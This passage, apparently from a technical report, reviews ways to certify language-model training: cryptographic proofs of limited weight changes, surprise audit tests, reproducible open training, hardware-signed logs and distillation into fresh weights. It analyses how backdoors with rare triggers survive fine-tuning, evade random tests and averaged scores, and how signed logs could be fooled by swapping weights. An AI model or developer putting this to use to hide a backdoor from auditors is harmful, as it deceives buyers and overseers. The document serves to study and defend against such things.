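To prove the rank limit, the prover treats the entries of Δ as the coefficients of a polynomial P(X, Y) = Σ Δ_ij X^i Y^j. If Δ has rank r, P is a sum of r products f_k(X)·g_k(Y). The prover commits to these functions, and the verifier checks that the sum equals P at one random point. If the rank is higher than r, no choice of f_k and g_k makes the sum identical to P, and the two agree at a random point with probability at most D/q, where D is the degree of P and q is the size of the field. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a field of about 2^255 elements, this bound is about 10^-73.

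The proof for the third limit is similar. The prover commits to a list of at most k changes, and the verifier compares a random weighted sum of the real differences with the same sum over the list. An undeclared change goes undetected with probability 1/q.

These proofs take little compute because they don't cover the training steps. For a model with 7 billion weights, Shang and Chen report that proving took 8.2 minutes on one graphics card and produced a 3.8-megabyte proof, which can be checked in about a third of a second. A stage proof, by contrast, takes minutes for every training step.

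The norm limit is less well supported than the rank and sparsity limits. The verifier adds up the entries of Δ with random plus and minus signs, repeats this many times, and accepts if every total is below a threshold. Shang and Chen claim that this almost always rejects a drift more than 10 per cent over the limit. But their proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which shows that large totals are rare, while the claim requires them to be common. With ε = 0.05, an error setting of 2^-30 and ε^-2·ln(2^30) totals, the threshold is about 7.8ε. By the same inequality, a drift 10 per cent over the limit would fail the check less than once in five million attempts. Until someone repairs the proof, a certificate should rely on the rank and sparsity limits.

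Shang and Chen assume that the base model is trusted, and they state that their proofs do not certify behaviour. A valid proof rules out large undeclared changes, such as a fine-tuning service rewriting whole layers. They argue that planting a backdoor usually takes a larger or higher-rank change than ordinary fine-tuning. A rank limit therefore makes planting a backdoor harder but can't rule it out, since the researchers who compared models with their bases planted a working one with LoRA alone.

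The proof also gives no protection against a backdoor in the base model, and a strict limit on weight changes can guarantee that part of the backdoor survives. In the two-weight model, the triggered output starts at b_0. If the combined change to a and b has a norm of at most ε, the triggered output can fall by at most √2·ε. With ε = 0.3·b_0, at least about 58 per cent of the backdoor's effect must remain, whatever data the developer used.

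### Tests chosen after the commitment

A surprise test covers the finished model, so it doesn't matter whether the model learned a behaviour in pretraining or later. The protocol of Liang and colleagues has five steps.

1. The auditor fixes a scoring rule and an acceptable range of scores, and the developer turns the rule and the architecture into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
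3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model on them, commits to the intermediate values and the score, and proves each layer's computation, working back from the last layer to the first.
5. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score is in the range.

The proof shows that the committed weights get this score on these sequences. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a successful forgery at about 2^-127 under standard assumptions. The computation uses a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so a verifier also has to assume that the version customers use behaves the same way. For a safety test, the auditor can score the probability the model assigns to a given refusal, which is not quite the same as observing what it would write.

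For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof for one sequence of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it takes less than half a second. The proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes. At 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. Committing to the weights takes about half an hour at that size, but the developer does this only once per model.

These figures are sums of separate measurements of selected operations on synthetic numbers. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof of a real model on a real test, and they estimated some figures for the larger models from measurements at other sizes. The true totals are probably higher, though still far below those for proving every training step.

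The main weakness is coverage. Suppose that one in a billion of the inputs the auditor might choose contains the trigger. The chance that a million random tests include at least one is

1 − (1 − 10^-9)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1 per cent

At 131 seconds per test, a million tests would take about four years on one graphics card or a day and a half on 1,000 cards, which a large developer could afford. A 95 per cent chance of encountering the trigger would require about 3 billion tests, or some 12,500 years on one card.

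Even a test that contains the trigger may go unnoticed if the auditor sees only an average. Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger and raises the model's loss on the expected refusal by 9. The average loss then rises by 0.000009, while Liang and colleagues expect such a score to detect differences of around 0.3. The auditor would do better to ask for the number of tests on which the loss exceeds some limit, or for a separate proof of each result.

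A surprise test is therefore good evidence about common behaviour and about any trigger the auditor already suspects. It cannot rule out other behaviours with rare triggers, whatever their source.

### An openly trained base model

A company that downloads its base model can choose one whose makers published the training data, code and settings as well as the weights. Outsiders can then search the data, as Godey and colleagues did when they looked for benchmark questions in OLMo-2's. If somebody discovers a trigger, anyone can search the data for it and find the documents that introduced it.

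Outsiders can also repeat the training. If they end up with exactly the released weights, they know that the published data and code produced those weights and that nobody edited them afterwards. But a full repeat requires "a replica of the original training compute", as Liang and colleagues put it.

The makers can split this work between groups by publishing checkpoints saved during the run. With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, 100 groups could each repeat 1 per cent of the training, starting from one checkpoint and comparing their result with the next. If every part matches and the first part starts from properly random weights, the groups have checked the whole run, whereas random sampling would leave gaps. Each checkpoint must include the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights. Adam keeps two extra numbers per weight, so a model with 2 billion weights needs about 24 gigabytes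 per checkpoint at four bytes per number, or 2.4 terabytes for all 100.

But an exact match is hard to get. The groups need the same batches in the same order, the same random numbers and the same software. Their arithmetic must also round in the same way, and rounding can change with the type of chip or the number of cards that share the work. A tiny difference in one step changes the next gradient, so the two runs drift apart. If a group ends up with slightly different weights, it can't tell from this alone whether the cause was rounding or a small deliberate edit. The makers can force the cards to give repeatable results, with the modest slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured, but they have to do so during the original run.

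*Training Witnesses* offers a check that needs less computation, for a verifier who knows the true starting weights and optimiser state. For each update, the trainer's machine logs a signed record containing a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. The system replays randomly chosen updates to check them. It fingerprints a weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. A dishonest update that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights, which makes a replay more likely to expose it. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

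The security of this log depends on the program that signs it, which runs on the trainer's machine. The designers scramble the program and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That seems reasonable for their main purpose of making research results easier to trust. It is a weaker basis for a safety certificate, because a developer with a lot to gain could spend months studying the program. Their formal proofs assume a stronger design, in which a cryptographic proof covers the signing program itself, but the fast version they tested doesn't include that cryptographic proof.

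A successful repeat rules out tampering with the weights, but it also reproduces any backdoor that came from poisoned documents in the corpus.

### Training logs signed by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) requires trust in a chip manufacturer instead of trust in a scrambled program. The processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. It also signs a hash of the software it initially loaded, and a remote verifier can check the signature against the manufacturer's key.

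*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses a TEE to record a model's history. At each stage, the system hashes the input data and models, records the operations and settings, hashes the result, and signs the record with a key created inside the TEE. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back from a released model. In small tests with an older language model (BERT) and a model that ranks search results, the system added less than 8 per cent overhead to training.

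Both tests started from pretrained models, so the chain had the same gap as a stage proof. To extend the chain back through pretraining, the makers of the base model would have to log pretraining as it runs, because nobody can add a trustworthy log afterwards.

Secure hardware adds far less overhead than cryptographic proof. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight Nvidia B200 cards with and without the protection, and found an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent, all of it from encrypting the traffic between cards. On a 100-million-dollar run, that would be 10 to 13 million dollars. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for zero-knowledge proofs of logistic regression.

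But Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in such systems, and they tested only one machine. They did not measure the overhead of the signed reports, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Frontier pretraining uses thousands of machines, and the overhead of protecting the traffic between them could be quite different.

The protection also has gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 cards leave their memory and the traffic between cards unencrypted, and the next generation adds encryption for both. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on the newer B300 systems, a customer still can't verify the software that manages the connections between cards, or how that software routes the traffic. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage* warns that an attacker may replace the weights after the hardware has measured them. The log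 would then contain a correct hash of the original weights, but the model would have run on the replacements.

The value of a signed log also depends on who runs the machines. The threat model of Spoczynski and colleagues excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. A developer that owns its data centre is well placed to try both. A log is better evidence if an independent company runs the machines and has no reason to help the developer cheat.

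If the hardware is secure and the log covers pretraining, the verifier learns which software ran on which data, but the log doesn't rule out poisoned documents.

### Distilling into fresh weights

A developer can discard suspicious weights instead of repairing them. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it can pick up only what shows in the teacher's outputs on the distillation texts.

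Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this as a way to remove known abilities. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a comparison model on English alone. Two students then learned to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both matched the outputs almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on Korean. The student that started from the bilingual model's weights recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

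The old weights therefore still contained much of what the model needed for Korean, even though its outputs did not show it. In further experiments without a clean teacher, Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in the bilingual model by standard methods, then distilled that model into a randomly initialized student. The student again resisted relearning Korean much better than the suppressed model did.

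This is expensive, because the student has to learn nearly everything again. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by starting the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At the strongest setting, the student was as hard to retrain as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost. For a 100-million-dollar base model, that would be 60 to 80 million dollars, if the ratio still applies at that size. In a cheaper test on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, they set α = 0.25 and distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as in the original pretraining. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent on average.

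Lee and colleagues knew which ability they wanted to remove and did not test backdoors with secret triggers, but the two-weight model gives some idea of what to expect. The teacher computes b_0·t, and the student starts with both weights at 0. If no distillation text contains the trigger and t = 0 throughout, the student's b gets no gradient and stays at 0, so the backdoor is gone. If t = 0.1 on every ordinary input, the student's triggered output ends at 11 per cent of the teacher's, whereas repairing the old weights left 89 per cent. Training changes b very little in both cases, so the backdoor mostly survives repair, where b starts at b_0, but mostly fails to form in the student, where b starts at 0.

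The same reasoning counts against the version that takes less compute. With α = 0.25 and no noise, the student starts with b at 75 per cent of b_0, and b stays there if t = 0 on all the distillation texts.

A long distillation run can also copy a backdoor slowly. If t is 0 on half of the ordinary inputs and 0.1 on the rest, the gap between the student's b and the teacher's halves about every 2,800 steps at the learning rate used earlier. After 28,000 steps, the gap has shrunk by 99.9 per cent. Distillation takes far more steps than safety fine-tuning, so it may be long enough to transfer a backdoor that fine-tuning is too short to remove.

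Other hidden behaviours would transfer more easily. A bias without a trigger affects ordinary outputs, so the student learns it from them. A trigger that is a common topic will appear in the distillation texts. If the developer reuses the original pretraining corpus, poisoned documents in it can activate the teacher's backdoor and pass the backdoor on to the student. Hidden behaviours could also transfer through subliminal learning.

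Distillation is most promising against a supplier who edited the weights or fine-tuned them to respond to a rare secret phrase, because such a supplier can influence the new model only through the teacher's outputs on texts the developer chose. But distillation is itself a long training run, and the available stage proofs don't apply to it because they cover only LoRA.

### Wording for a certificate that covers fine-tuning only

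Some of this research already comes with suitable warnings. Liang and colleagues write that nobody should read their certificate as "a broader guarantee about a model's safety, provenance, or fitness". A warning in a paper does little for a buyer who sees only the certificate, so the certificate itself should state the limits. For a stage proof with no other evidence, it could read:

> We have proved that the released weights, with hash h_T, result from running fine-tuning procedure F for N steps on the dataset with commitment C, starting from the weights with hash h_0, within the rounding tolerances listed below. This proof is evidence against undeclared changes between h_0 and h_T. It does not show who trained the starting weights, what data they used, whether those weights contain hidden behaviours, whether the fine-tuning dataset is free of harmful examples, or whether the released model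 behaves safely. Any hidden behaviours in the starting weights may have survived this fine-tuning.

The title should be "certificate of fine-tuning" rather than "certificate of safety fine-tuning", unless the developer also reveals how many safety examples the run used and who labelled them. The final sentence should stay even if the developer has strong test results. Those results belong in a separate sentence, such as "The released model refused 999,990 of 1,000,000 harmful requests that the auditor chose after we had committed to the weights."
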